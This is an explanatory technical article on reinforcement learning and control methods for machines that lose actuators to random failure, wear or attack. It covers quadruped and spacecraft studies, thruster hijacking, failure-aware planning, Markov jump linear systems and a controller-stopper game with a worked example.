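# Reinforcement learning controllers that tolerate component failures and attacks that disable parts

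## Component failures, attacks and learned controllers

Fault-tolerant reinforcement learning is the study of learned controllers that keep a machine or network working after one of its parts stops. Reinforcement learning builds a controller by trial and error. Software tries actions, usually in a simulator, and an algorithm makes the actions that earn more reward more likely. Equipment usually doesn't break in these simulations, but real equipment loses motors, sensors, power lines and, where several robots work together, teammates. The field's main concern is abrupt failure, in which a part stops working within one control step and stays impaired. Small or brief disturbances, such as a gust of wind or a light shove, are a different problem.

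Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, tested the loss of torque in one knee in mid-stride on Kyon, a 68 kg four-legged robot with three motors in each leg. Their controller is a neural network that takes in sensor readings 50 times a second and outputs a stepping frequency and a target angle for each of the twelve joints. A feedback loop converts the difference between each joint's target and actual angles into motor torque. To simulate a power loss, the software multiplies one joint's torque by zero. The joint then turns freely under any load on it, and if the foot was carrying weight, that corner of the body drops.

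Kyon kept walking because its network had been trained on simulated power losses. A network trained only on intact hardware may well let the robot fall, partly because its commands no longer have their usual effect. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, write a joint's executed action as the commanded action times a health value between 0 (dead) and 1 (sound). In ordinary training that value is always 1, so nothing in the data links a limp knee to shifting weight onto the other three legs. The robot also enters states it never visited in training, with its trunk tipping towards one corner and a knee folded when the network commanded a straight leg. The network still outputs commands in these states, but it was never rewarded for choosing good ones there. Hou, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Task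 Learning of Active Fault-Tolerant Controller for Leg Failures in Quadruped robots*, warn that a controller that keeps its old motion pattern may soon produce irrational commands and cause serious physical damage.

How often the robot falls depends on which joint fails. *FT-WBC* (Zhong, Mai and colleagues, 2026) simulated a quadruped that carries an arm, and removed all torque from one leg joint at a time. The arm makes this a hard test because it raises the centre of mass and tilts the body when it reaches for things. Robo-Duet, a controller with no provision for faults, failed at once when a knee lost power. With an unpowered hip or thigh joint, it stayed upright in 39% to 50% of trials. Its average over six joints, with the knees counted as zero, was 29.4%, compared with 80.8% for the fault-tolerant controller.

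Controllers without learning have the same problem. In *Architecting Autonomy for Safe Microgravity Free-Flyer Inspection* (2026), the controller of a free-flying inspection robot plans with a model of the intact robot. With four of its twelve thrusters not working, the robot failed to complete its inspection path and eventually collided with an obstacle.

### The terms of reinforcement learning

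The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step, the system is in a state s, the controller takes an action a and receives a reward, and the system moves to a next state with a probability that depends only on s and a. For a walking robot, the state includes the joint angles and the body's tilt, and the reward might increase as the robot's speed approaches the speed the operator requested. A policy, written π, assigns to each state either an action or a probability for each action.

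The return is the discounted sum of all rewards from now on, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Gravina and colleagues set γ to 0.97, so at 50 steps a second, a reward one second away counts about 22% as much as an immediate one. The value function V(s) is a policy's average return from state s, and training searches for a policy whose values are as high as possible. A policy's nominal performance is its return when nothing fails.

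Baldes, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *A Model for Optimal Resilient Planning Subject to Fallible Actuators*, recall an older interpretation of the discount factor. Discounting rewards by γ per step gives the same expected total as ending the process with probability 1 − γ at each step, with no reward afterwards. Ordinary discounting therefore already contains a crude model of failure in which the whole machine stops working at once, but it does not represent a robot that keeps operating after some of its parts fail.

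To account for failures, Baldes and colleagues add to every state a mode, which is the list of actuators that still work. An actuator is any part that acts on the world, such as a motor or a thruster. Without the mode, the same state and action can lead to different results depending on whether, for example, a robot's knee motor has power, so the process is no longer Markov. Adding modes makes the state space much larger. Twelve motors that can each be working or dead give 2¹², or 4,096, modes, and each mode needs its own copy of the original state space.

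Training takes place mostly in simulation, where falls damage no hardware and thousands of robots can learn at once. Gravina and colleagues ran 8,192 copies of Kyon in parallel, in episodes of up to 20 seconds. In each episode, the program weakened one randomly chosen joint from a random moment until the end, a technique called fault injection. A policy trained without it has no experience of damage, and Mguni (2019) argues in *Cutting Your Losses* that policies from such idealised simulators can be vastly inadequate once parts start to fail.

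### Kinds of failure

How a part behaves after it fails matters as much as which part fails. *A Survey on Active Fault-Tolerant Control Systems* (2020) distinguishes three types of actuator failure and gives an aviation example of each. A floating actuator moves freely and exerts no force, as the control surfaces of a Boeing 747 did over Japan in 1985 after the hydraulic fluid drained away. A locked actuator stays where it jammed. A runaway actuator moves at full speed to the end of its range, as the lower rudder of another 747 did over Alaska in 2002.

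The main failures in walking robots are free-swinging and locked joints, according to *Saving the Limping* (2022), and the two call for different gaits. A leg with a free-swinging knee can hardly carry weight, while a leg with a locked knee can still support the robot but gets in the way when it swings. In simulations by Hou and colleagues, a small quadruped with two unpowered joints in one leg learned to hop on the other three legs. With the same two joints locked, it learned a wiggling walk that shifted its balance from side to side.

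Sensors can also fail, which leaves the machine itself undamaged but makes the controller act on false readings. Jiang (2005), in the review *Fault-tolerant Control Systems*, considers actuator faults harder to deal with, because engineers can often fit several sensors and check them against each other, whereas actuators limit what the machine can physically do. Actuator faults are also common. *Approximate Energetic Resilience of Nonlinear Systems under Partial Loss of Control Authority* (2025) reports that they make up 44% of all faults in the systems that control the orientation of spacecraft.

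A failure can also disable more than one part. Mguni distinguishes a stoppage of the whole system, after which the controller can no longer act and receives a final penalty, from the loss of some actuators, after which it continues with a smaller set of actions. Losing a robot from a team is much like losing a motor from a robot, except that each remaining robot may have its own policy.

The 2020 survey also classifies faults by their timing. Abrupt faults develop faster than the machine's normal dynamics, incipient faults start small, and intermittent faults come and go. Baldes and colleagues assume that a dead actuator never recovers, while Hou and colleagues let some simulated faults clear after a short time, so the robot also had to learn to return from hopping to normal walking. This matters in practice because a loose connector can cut a motor's power for half a second and then restore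 it.

The causes of component failure fall roughly into chance, wear and attack. A chance failure has a probability per step, called the hazard rate, so a designer can average over such failures. With wear, that probability depends on the controller's behaviour, because each use of a part may break it. The controller can then do better by sparing a part that the robot will need later. An attacker can choose the most harmful moment, such as cutting power to a knee while that leg bears the load, whereas random failures happen at that moment only some of the time. Mguni models the attacker as a player in a controller–stopper game, in which one side steers the system and the other chooses when to stop it or one of its parts.

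Papers differ on whether the controller can observe the failure. Baldes and colleagues assume that the robot can try an actuator and that some indicator will show if it did not respond. Hou and colleagues say that the controllers of legged robots typically cannot sense the condition of their own joints. A simulator can supply the true condition of every joint during training, but the deployed policy must rely on ordinary sensor readings and its own recent commands.

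### Disabling and takeover

An adversary disables a part by switching it off, so it contributes nothing. In a takeover, the adversary instead commands the part and can make it work against the controller.

Suppose several thrusters push a spacecraft along one axis, each with any force between −1 and +1. The controller's authority is the largest net push it can guarantee in either direction. Three working thrusters give an authority of 3. If one goes dead, the authority falls to 2. If an attacker hijacks one instead, the authority falls to 1, because the hijacked thruster can push with a force of 1 against the other two. A craft with only two thrusters has an authority of 1 after one goes dead and 0 after one is hijacked, because the remaining thruster can cancel the hijacked one but has no force left to move the craft. In general, each dead thruster reduces the authority by 1 and each hijacked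 thruster reduces it by 2, so losing k of n thrusters leaves n − k if they are dead and n − 2k if they are hijacked.

Bouvier and Ornik (2022), in *Resilience of Linear Systems to Partial Loss of Control Authority*, give the calculation for any number of axes. They start with the forces that the controller's own actuators can produce and keep only those it could still deliver after cancelling whatever the hijacked actuators do. In the three-thruster case, the controller's own forces range from −2 to 2 and the remaining forces from −1 to 1. The paper builds on a theorem by Hájek, which shows that a linear system can reach rest against every possible hijacked input if and only if it could do so using only the remaining forces, with no hijacked input.

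A part can also behave like this by accident. After the Nauka module docked with the International Space Station, a software failure fired its thrusters, and the station lost control of its orientation for 45 minutes. Other thrusters counteracted Nauka's until it ran out of fuel. The worst-case figure is pessimistic for such accidents because no one is choosing the misfiring thruster's output to do the most harm. If one of three thrusters sticks at +1, the craft can still produce any net force from −1 to +3.

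In another respect the figures are optimistic, because they assume that the controller can read the hijacked thruster's output and respond instantly. *Delayed resilient trajectory tracking after partial loss of control authority over actuators* (2023) points out that real sensors and thrusters are likely too slow. If a hijacked thruster pushing at +1 is cancelled by a working one at −1, and the hijacked one then flips to −1, the craft receives a total force of −2 until the controller catches up. The same paper shows that a spacecraft with one uncontrolled thruster and such a delay can still complete an orbital inspection safely.

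Older theory usually leaves out takeovers. Bouvier and Ornik observe that work on actuator failure usually covers only actuators that weaken or lock in place. The 2020 survey does include runaway actuators and false commands from intruders among the faults that engineers must expect, but listing a fault does not prove that a controller can survive it. For reinforcement learning, disabling is simpler to model because it only removes actions from the controller, while a takeover gives the adversary its own actions at every step.

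### Passive and active fault tolerance

Every method of surviving a failure relies on redundancy, which is capacity the machine does not need while everything works. Jiang calls it the key to any fault-tolerant control system. A quadruped has some redundancy because it can hobble on three legs. The craft with two thrusters, one of them hijacked, has none, and training its controller cannot add any.

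Jiang divides fault-tolerant controllers by how they use that spare capacity. A passive controller uses one fixed control law, which its designers try to find by requiring acceptable performance under every failure they foresee. It needs no diagnosis and loses no time when a part fails, but it has to be conservative even when nothing is wrong, and it offers no assurance about unforeseen failures. An active controller detects failures during operation and reconfigures itself in response. It can perform better in each mode if the diagnosis is correct and arrives in time.

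There may be only seconds to respond to a failure. Jiang cites American Airlines Flight 191, a DC-10 that crashed in 1979. Later analysis found that the pilot had about 15 seconds to react and that a correct response could have saved the aircraft. On Delta Flight 1080, in 1977, one of the elevators jammed at 19 degrees up without the pilot's knowledge. He worked out how to fly with the remaining controls and landed safely, a manual form of active fault tolerance. Hybrid designs use a passive controller to keep the machine stable while the fault is still being diagnosed.

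Learned policies blur the line between passive and active controllers. The network on Kyon counts as active here because its behaviour changes with the mode, although it has fixed weights and no separate diagnostic unit, like a passive controller. Its input includes the last three sets of sensor readings, and training pushes it to infer from them the joint information available in the simulator.

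Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches on a simulated Go2 quadruped on flat ground, with between one and eight joints weakened or dead. A policy trained with intact joints had an average return of 12.37. Training on damaged joints, without estimating their condition, raised that to 18.22, and adding an estimate for each joint raised it to 36.07. About a quarter of the gain therefore came from exposure to damage alone. Training and testing used the same kind of damage, scaled-down joint commands, so the comparison provides little evidence for or against Jiang's further claim that a well-designed active controller can also handle unforeseen failures.

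## Failures that occur at random

The simplest random failure stops the whole machine. Suppose that at the end of every step the machine dies with probability h, whatever state it is in and whatever the controller has just done. This h is a constant hazard rate. If a dead machine earns nothing, the controller collects the value of the next state only with probability 1 − h, so

V(s) = maxₐ { r(s,a) + γ(1 − h) E[V(s′)] }

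Here E averages over the possible next states s′. This is a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it. It differs from the equation for a machine that never fails only in having γ(1 − h) in place of γ. Any standard algorithm can therefore handle this kind of failure once the designer lowers the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and h = 0.01, the new discount factor is 0.9801. The effective horizon, which is the sum of the weights on all future rewards, falls from 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 steps to 1/(1 − 0.9801) ≈ 50 steps.

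The lower discount makes the controller favor earlier payoffs. With a discount of 0.99, a payoff of 16 after 60 steps is worth more than a payoff of 10 after 20 steps, but with a discount of 0.9801 it is worth less. The lower discount doesn't make the controller avoid any state to reduce risk, because every state carries the same risk.

A constant hazard also means that an old part is as likely to last another hour as a new one. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) notes that only a constant hazard has this memoryless property. If wear raises the hazard, the state has to include the part's age or past use, or the process is no longer Markov.

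### Hazards that depend on behaviour

Most machines can still do something after a failure, and most controllers can influence when one happens. Let h(s,a) be the probability that action a in state s causes a failure, and let G(s′) be the post-failure value, the return the controller can still expect from s′ once the part has gone. Then

V(s) = maxₐ { r(s,a) + γ E[(1 − h(s,a)) V(s′) + h(s,a) G(s′)] }

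Mguni calls the same G a "bequest function" and uses it with a random failure time that does not depend on the controller's actions. For a robot that loses an actuator, G is the value of the best policy that uses only the remaining actuators.

The size of G, the expected return after a failure, can reverse the best decision. For example, a robot might walk fast, earning 1 per step with a 2% chance of failure at each step, or slowly, earning 0.8 with a 0.5% chance. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, slow walking is worth 53.5 and fast walking only 33.6 if the robot earns nothing after a failure. If a failure instead leaves the robot with a limp that earns 0.7 per step and never gets worse, G is 70. Fast walking is then worth 80.1 and slow walking 76.7, so training a robot to limp well can change how it should walk before any failure.

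Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the case in which G is zero. In their version, the failure comes before the step's reward, so the probability of continuing, α(s,a), multiplies both the reward and the discount. They use "failures" to penalise a simulated walker that exceeds its operating limits, and they warn against confusing these with physical breakdown, but the same mathematics applies to both.

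They show that when the hazard is constant, adding the same number to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. When the hazard depends on behaviour, adding a positive number rewards the robot for staying alive. A robot that receives only penalties for using energy does best by breaking down quickly, because the penalties then stop. If the designer turns an energy penalty f between 0 and 1 into a reward of 1 − f, the robot has a reason to survive.

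### The Fallible Actuator MDP

Machines often lose their parts one at a time, so after one part fails, the controller faces a new problem in which more parts can fail. The Fallible Actuator MDP of Baldes and colleagues includes this nesting in its definition, which has eight components: S, m, U, T, F, R, ρ and γ. The states S, rewards R and discount factor γ are the usual ones. The robot has m actuators, and U assigns each action to exactly one of them.

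The reliability function ρ(s,u) is the probability that the actuator survives when the robot takes action u in state s, so the hazard is 1 − ρ(s,u). The robot moves according to the nominal transition law T if the actuator survives, and according to a second law, F, on the step when it breaks. After that step, the robot can't take any of that actuator's actions. F differs from T because parts break mid-action, and a wheel that seizes halfway through a turn leaves the robot in a different place from a completed turn. Actuators fail only when used, so an idle actuator can't break. A reliability of zero describes a single-use device such as a parachute.

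Write I for the mode and I∖k for the same mode without actuator k. The value of state s in mode I is

V_I(s) = max_u { R(s,u) + γ Σ_s′ [ ρ(s,u) T(s′|s,u) V_I(s′) + (1 − ρ(s,u)) F(s′|s,u) V_I∖k(s′) ] }

The maximum runs over the actions of working actuators, and k is the actuator that performs u. The post-failure value G is now V_I∖k, the value function of the mode in which k has failed. That function depends on the value functions of modes with one more actuator missing, and so on until no actuator works.

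Each of the 2ᵐ modes has its own value function. Even on a grid of 36 squares, the 4,096 modes of twelve actuators give 147,456 combinations of square and mode. A general-purpose solver sweeps over all of them repeatedly until the values converge.

Failures are permanent, however, so a mode's values depend only on each other and on the values of modes with fewer working parts. Baldes and colleagues therefore use a planner that starts with the mode in which nothing works, then solves the modes with one working actuator, then those with two, and so on. When it reaches a mode, the values it needs from earlier modes are already fixed, so it only has to solve a small problem the size of the original grid.

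A robot can always leave an extra actuator unused, so a mode is worth at least as much as any mode in which only some of the same actuators work. The planner can therefore save more computation by starting each calculation from the highest value it has already computed for those modes.

Baldes and colleagues measured each method's effort by counting how often it read or wrote a value. On a six-by-six grid, the general-purpose solver quickly became infeasible beyond six actuators. The mode-by-mode planner could handle more, and with the better starting guesses it solved problems with twelve actuators for about the effort it otherwise needed for ten. Every method's effort still grows exponentially with the number of actuators, so the improvements make only a few more actuators feasible.

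The planner also does not use a symmetry in the test. The twelve actuators are six copies each of two originals, and copies are interchangeable, so a planner would only need to track how many of each kind still work. This would reduce the number of modes from 4,096 to 49. Real machines often have similar symmetries. A walking robot is harder to fit into the model because it drives all its motors at every step, whereas each action in the model uses a single actuator. The robot's equation would need a term for every motor, or combination of motors, that might break during the step.

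### Keeping a part in reserve

Baldes and colleagues illustrate the model with a robot that has wheels and tracks and can use one set at a time. The wheels are faster on roads but less reliable, while the tracks work anywhere at moderate speed. The robot has to get from A to B. The main route follows an access road and then crosses a bridge on a highway whose minimum speed is too high for the tracks. The other route leads over sand and grass, where the robot needs its tracks. After one failure the robot can continue with whichever set still works, and after two it is stuck.

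A planner that ignores failure has the robot drive on its wheels for the whole main route. In the execution Baldes and colleagues show, the wheels fail just before the bridge, so the robot has to return to A on its tracks and start again over the sand.

The failure-aware policy takes the same route but uses the wheels less on the way to the bridge, so that they are more likely to work when it needs them there. On the published grid, it uses wheels for the first four squares of the lower road, tracks for the next four, and wheels again from the bridge onwards. A wheel failure on the first four squares presumably does little harm, since the robot is still close to the start of the other route. After the bridge, the robot can finish on its tracks if the wheels fail. If wheels failed with probability 2% per square, for example, driving all eight squares before the bridge on wheels would give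 a 15% chance of reaching it without working wheels, and driving only four on wheels would give 8%.

An alternative is to make a new plan whenever something breaks. Baldes and colleagues call this approach "panglossian", after the optimistic tutor in Voltaire's *Candide*, because each new plan assumes that nothing else will fail. Even a perfect plan for the damaged robot would come too late, because the robot would already be at the bridge with no wheels. Replanning leaves out the equation's V_I∖k term, which is weighted by the probability of the failure and affects decisions made before it happens. The resulting loss has no upper limit. If the bridge leads to an island and the wheels fail after the crossing, the robot is stranded there.

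A robot's momentum can also serve as a backup. De Maddalena, Verhagen and Tumova (2026), in *Resilient Motion Planning for Free-Flying Space Robots under Actuator Failures*, rely on the fact that a spacecraft without thrust keeps drifting in a straight line. Their planner searches for the path with the highest probability of reaching a goal region behind an obstacle. The best path gets out from behind the obstacle early and then points the robot's velocity at the goal. From then on, the robot would arrive even if every thruster failed.

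The planned probability of success was 95.1%, assuming a 1% probability of failure on each leg of the path. The remaining 4.9% comes entirely from failures during the first manoeuvre, when drifting would miss the goal. An earlier, unfinished plan from the same search reached 87.8%, but de Maddalena and colleagues give no figure for a planner that ignores failures, so the benefit of planning for them is unknown. They also ran the plan on a physical robot that floats over a flat floor. In single runs, they turned off all thrusters after the risky manoeuvre, and the robot still reached the goal.

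### Markov jump linear systems

Control engineers have studied random mode switching for decades with a model that suits continuous motion better than a grid does. In a Markov jump linear system, the state x is a list of numbers such as positions and speeds, and while the system is in mode i it follows

xₜ₊₁ = Aᵢxₜ + Bᵢuₜ

In mode i, the matrix Aᵢ describes how the system moves without control, and Bᵢ describes how the control u affects it. A dead motor turns one column of B into zeros. The mode jumps from i to j with a fixed probability pᵢⱼ. The controller is designed to minimise the expected sum of xᵀQᵢx + uᵀRᵢu, which penalises deviation from the target and control effort.

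Jansch-Porto, Hu and Dullerud (2020), in *Policy Optimization for Markovian Jump Linear Quadratic Control*, set out the standard solution. The best controller is u = −Kᵢx, with one gain matrix per mode:

Kᵢ = (Rᵢ + BᵢᵀEᵢBᵢ)⁻¹ BᵢᵀEᵢAᵢ, where Eᵢ = Σⱼ pᵢⱼPⱼ

Pᵢ = Qᵢ + AᵢᵀEᵢAᵢ − AᵢᵀEᵢBᵢKᵢ

The quantity xᵀPᵢx is the expected future cost from state x in mode i. Each Pᵢ depends on Eᵢ, an average over the modes that may come next, so the equations for all the modes are linked and are called coupled Riccati equations. The average plays the same role as the V_I∖k term in the grid model.

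In a one-dimensional example, let x be a position error that changes by exactly u while the motor works, with Q and R both equal to 1. If the motor never fails, the best gain is 0.62, so the controller removes 62% of the error at each step. If the motor instead has a 10% chance per step of failing permanently, after which the error shrinks by only 10% per step without control, the best gain rises to 0.67. The controller corrects more of the error now because it may not be able to later.

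However, the controller can't make the motor last longer by using it less, because the switching probabilities don't depend on the state x or the control input u. This model therefore doesn't cover the wheels-and-tracks strategy.

Treating each mode separately is risky here too. *Identification and Adaptive Control of Markov Jump Systems* (Sattar, Du and colleagues, 2021) describes systems in which every mode is stable by itself, yet random switching makes the state grow on average. This can happen when each mode amplifies a disturbance before damping it and switches keep occurring during the amplification. A system can also be stable on average even though one of its modes is unstable. In the paper's example, the state grows by 20% per step in one mode and shrinks by 30% in the other, but the average squared state tends to zero because visits to the growing mode are short. If that mode were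 a permanent failure, the state would grow without limit.

Learning methods aim to control these systems without a model known in advance. *Policy Learning of MDPs with Mixed Continuous/Discrete Variables* (2020) covers the case where the system matrices, costs and switching probabilities are all unknown. Jansch-Porto and colleagues prove that three gradient-based methods converge to the best gains, even though the optimisation problem is not convex. Sattar and colleagues estimate the matrices and switching probabilities from a single run of T steps, with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√T. If the controller keeps updating from these estimates, its total excess cost over the best controller grows roughly as √T, so the excess per step tends to zero. In *Model-Free Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Linear Quadratic Problems with Regime Switching* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues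 prove convergence for a continuous-time method that learns from recorded trajectories without a model of the dynamics.

The convergence proofs of Jansch-Porto, Sattar and Zhang all start from a controller that keeps the system stable as it switches at random. Finding such a controller is a large part of the problem for a machine that falls over when a motor fails.

The result of Sattar and colleagues also requires the system to keep returning to every mode, so that the algorithm can observe each one many times, whereas a permanent failure happens only once. Narváez, Peralta and Candezano (2025), in *Finite-Horizon LQR for General Markov Jump Linear Systems*, observe that most of the literature, including recent model-free work, makes some assumption of this kind and so excludes permanent failures. They extend the Riccati equations to cover such failures over a fixed period, with known switching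 rates. In their satellite example, the probability that both thrusters have failed passes 94% by time 5, and the expected cost is still finite and computable. The rates are illustrative and too high for a real satellite, but the example shows that the calculation doesn't need a system that recovers.

### How far the assumptions hold

Both Baldes and de Maddalena take the failure probabilities as given. Manufacturers usually publish failure rates as an average per hour of operation, but ρ(s,u) requires a number for every action in every state. Errors in these numbers can change the decision. In the walking example with no value after failure, slow walking was better because fast walking had a hazard of 2%, but fast walking is better if its true hazard is below about 0.9%.

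Data on permanent failures accumulate slowly. Estimating a failure rate to within about 10% requires observing roughly 100 failures. For a motor that fails once in 10,000 hours, that means a million motor-hours, or about five weeks of continuous operation for a fleet of 100 twelve-motor robots. A single robot can't collect enough data on its own to estimate the rate in time to use it.

An uncertain hazard also differs from a known hazard with the same average. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) shows that a fixed discount factor corresponds to a constant hazard that is known exactly. Suppose instead that half the motors in a batch have a hazard of 1% per step and the other half 10%. A new motor of unknown type has a 5.5% chance of failing in its first step. If it survives 20 steps, it is probably one of the 1% motors, and its chance of failing in the next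 step is only about 2.2%. A controller that still assumes 5.5% is then too cautious, even though the motor's actual hazard has not changed.

The second assumption is that the controller can detect when a part has failed. In many machines, its observations may seem normal despite an undetected fault. In *Control of Markov Jump Linear Systems with Uncertain Lumpable Cluster Observations*, Persiani, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) design for the worst mode that fits such an observation.

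Assuming that failures are permanent mainly simplifies the computation. The planner can then solve the modes one at a time, starting with those that have the most failures. If faults can clear, as with a loose connector, the system can return to earlier modes, and the planner has to solve the connected modes together, though the equations remain valid. If parts wear gradually and only get worse, the planner can still solve the modes one at a time, but there are many more of them. Twelve joints with five levels of health each give about 244 million modes.

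Losing a part can make the others stronger. On de Maddalena's robot, shutting off the four sideways thrusters raised the largest forward force by 40% because of the way the platform regulates its air pressure. The planner groups similar failures by assuming that an intact robot can do everything a damaged one can, and this result violates that assumption. De Maddalena and colleagues note that a lower force limit in the model would make the assumption hold again.

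Baldes and colleagues assume that one failure does not cause another, and this is the assumption most likely to make a plan too optimistic. Their model does include one indirect link, because a robot without wheels uses its tracks more and wears them out sooner. But a given action is equally reliable in every mode. When a quadruped loses a leg, each of the other three carries a third more weight on average, and the motors in those legs may well become more likely to fail at every step.

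Common causes introduce a larger error into the calculation. Suppose that two redundant thrusters each have a 1% chance of failing during a mission. If the failures are independent, the robot has a 0.01% chance of losing both. If one in ten of each thruster's failures comes from a shared valve that stops both, that chance rises to about 0.11%, eleven times as high. The Boeing 747 that lost its hydraulic fluid over Japan is an extreme case, since all its control surfaces depended on that fluid. A planner that assumes independence will rely too heavily on a backup that may fail together with the part it is meant to replace.

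De Maddalena and colleagues allow for shared causes in two ways. They treat the loss of four thrusters as a single event and count any smaller failure within that group as the loss of all four, which reduces 256 modes to four. They also include a direct jump from full health to total loss, with a probability of 0.01% per leg, about four times what independent failures of the two groups would give. Baldes's model could include such jumps by linking each mode to modes several actuators down as well as to those just below. Every link would still point downwards, so the planner could still solve the modes in order. The model would also need the probability of each shared failure, which is harder to estimate than the reliability of a single part because such events are rarer.

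## An adversary that chooses when a part stops

A designer who prepares for failure at the worst possible moment doesn't need to know how likely any failure is. Mguni replaces random failures with a fictitious adversary that watches the machine and decides when to stop it or one of its parts. The controller learns its best response to this adversary in simulation.

The adversary's strategy is a stopping time, which is a rule for choosing when to stop the part using only what has been observed so far. An example is "cut the power the first time the left foot bears the full load." The rule "cut the power one step before the robot trips" doesn't qualify, because following it would require seeing the future.

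### The controller–stopper game

Suppose the controller follows policy π and the adversary uses stopping time τ. The controller's return from state s is

J^{τ,π}(s) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + … + γ^{τ−1} r(s_{τ−1},a_{τ−1}) + γ^τ G(s_τ) ]

The controller collects ordinary rewards until the stop and then receives the post-failure value G of the state it is in at that moment. It wants the policy that makes the worst case as good as possible:

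max_π min_τ J^{τ,π}(s)

Mguni's printed sum also includes the reward at time τ. The formula above matches the one-step equation he uses later, which includes rewards only up to τ − 1.

In Mguni's actuator example, G(s) is the best return available from s with the remaining actions, so the designer has to solve the damaged robot's problem before the intact robot's. The game allows only one stop, so it doesn't cover repeated failures, such as a team losing several members one after another.

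### One step of the game

The game becomes much easier to solve one step at a time. Suppose the value J(s′) of every possible next state is already known. In state s, the adversary can stop, which leaves the controller with G(s), or it can let the game continue. If the game continues, the controller picks the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. The adversary chooses whichever option is worth less to the controller, so the value of s is

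(TJ)(s) = min{ maxₐ [ r(s,a) + γ E J(s′) ], G(s) }

T is an operator, a procedure that turns one list of state values into another. The value of the game is the list that T leaves unchanged.

In this formula the adversary decides before the controller acts. If the adversary instead decided after seeing the action the controller had committed to, the value would be maxₐ min{ c(a), G(s) }, where c(a) is the return from action a if the game continues. The two values are always equal, so seeing the action first gives the adversary no advantage. Capping the returns at G(s) never reverses their order, so the action with the highest c(a) is still a best choice after the cap.

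This holds only if the stop comes before the action takes effect, so that G depends on the state alone. Parts can also break during an action, as in the model of Baldes and colleagues, and then it can matter whether the controller or the adversary chooses first. Suppose one action is worth 10 if the robot completes it and 0 if the part breaks during it, while another is worth 0 if completed and 10 if the part breaks. If the adversary sees the action before deciding, it can limit the controller to 0. If the adversary must decide first, the controller can respond and get 10. If both choose at the same time, the controller can pick each action with equal probability and get 5 on average.

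### Why the game has a single value

Capping two numbers at the same level never moves them further apart, so |min(x,g) − min(y,g)| ≤ |x − y|. Similarly, if each action's return changes by at most some amount, the best action's return changes by at most that amount. Now take two lists of values, J and J̃, that differ by at most d in any state. Their expected next-state values also differ by at most d, discounting shrinks this to γd, and neither the maximum nor the minimum enlarges it again. Therefore

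maxₛ |TJ(s) − TJ̃(s)| ≤ γ maxₛ |J(s) − J̃(s)|

An operator with this property is called a γ-contraction. It can leave only one list unchanged, because it brings any two different lists closer together, whereas two unchanged lists would stay the same distance apart. Applying T repeatedly, which is called value iteration, converges to that list from any starting list.

Mguni instead measures the difference between two lists by its mean square, weighting each state by how often the machine visits it in the long run. His proof has a gap because those frequencies change with the policy, while T compares actions that belong to different policies. Measuring by the largest difference closes the gap. Feng and Guo (2026), in *Discrete-Time Zero-Sum Markov Games with Control, Stopping, and State-Dependent Discounting*, give a proof of this kind for a more general game, in which both players can act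 and both can stop. They also weight the differences by state, which allows rewards to grow without limit. *Continuous-time Zero-Sum Stochastic Game with Stopping and Control* (2020) shows that the value is again the unique fixed point of an operator of this form for systems that jump between states at random moments in continuous time.

Feng and Guo show that the unchanged list, J\*, is what the two players can secure against each other, because each player has a strategy that guarantees it.

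In every state, the controller takes the action that maximises r(s,a) + γ E J\*(s′). J\*(s) is the smaller of G(s) and the value of continuing, so J\*(s) ≤ r(s,a) + γ E J\*(s′) for that action. Applying this inequality at each state before the stop shows that J\*(s₀) is at most the expected discounted rewards before the stop plus the discounted J\*(s_τ). J\* is also never more than G, so the controller's expected return is at least J\*(s₀) no matter when the stop comes.

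The adversary stops the first time that G(s) is no greater than the value of continuing. Until then, J\*(s) equals the value of continuing, which is at least r(s,a) + γ E J\*(s′) for every action the controller might take. The same substitution gives the opposite inequality, so no policy earns more than J\*(s₀). The controller can therefore guarantee at least J\*(s₀) and the adversary can hold it to that amount, which makes J\*(s₀) the value of the game. The maximum over policies and the minimum over stopping times can be taken in either order.

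The controller's guarantee also covers random failures. A random failure whose timing doesn't depend on future events is no worse than the worst stopping time, so the controller's average return is still at least J\*, whatever the hazard rate.

### A two-state example

In a simple example, a machine has two states, x and y, and the discount factor is 0.9. In x, the machine can run fast, which gives a reward of 2 and leads to y, or run slowly, which gives a reward of 1.5 and keeps it in x. State y gives a reward of 2 and leads back to x. It could be the moment when a running robot has only one foot on the ground. A failure does much more harm in y, where the post-failure value is G(y) = 2, than in x, where it is G(x) = 12.

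Without failures, the machine should run fast, because earning 2 at every step is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, compared with 15 for always running slowly.

With the adversary, y is worth only 2, because the adversary stops there to keep the controller from getting more than 2. Running fast in x is then worth 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8, and running slowly is worth 1.5 + 0.9 J(x). If J(x) is 12, running slowly is worth 12.3. This is more than G(x) = 12, so the adversary stops and the controller gets 12, which matches the assumed J(x). Because T is a contraction, this is the only solution.

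When both sides play optimally, the adversary stops the machine in x immediately, so the controller never gets to run slowly. The controller's plan to run slowly still matters because it makes an immediate stop the adversary's best option. If the controller planned to run fast instead, the adversary would wait one step and stop the machine in y, leaving the controller with 3.8.

Value iteration from zero gives these values for state x:

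| Sweep | Fast | Slow | J(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 4.92 | 4.92 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 5.93 | 5.93 |
| 15 | 3.8 | 12.15 | 12 |

Fast looks better for the first two sweeps because the calculation doesn't yet include enough future steps. From the third sweep on, slow is better because it keeps the machine in a state whose estimated value is still rising, while y stays at 2.

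Feng and Guo show that the error remaining after a sweep is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the largest change in that sweep, and here γ/(1 − γ) is 9. The largest change at sweep 3 was 1.12, so the error was at most 10.08. The true error was 7.08. They also give the stopping rule some tolerance. Without it, an adversary at sweep 14 would wait in x when it should stop, because the estimate for x is 11.84 and has not reached G(x) exactly.

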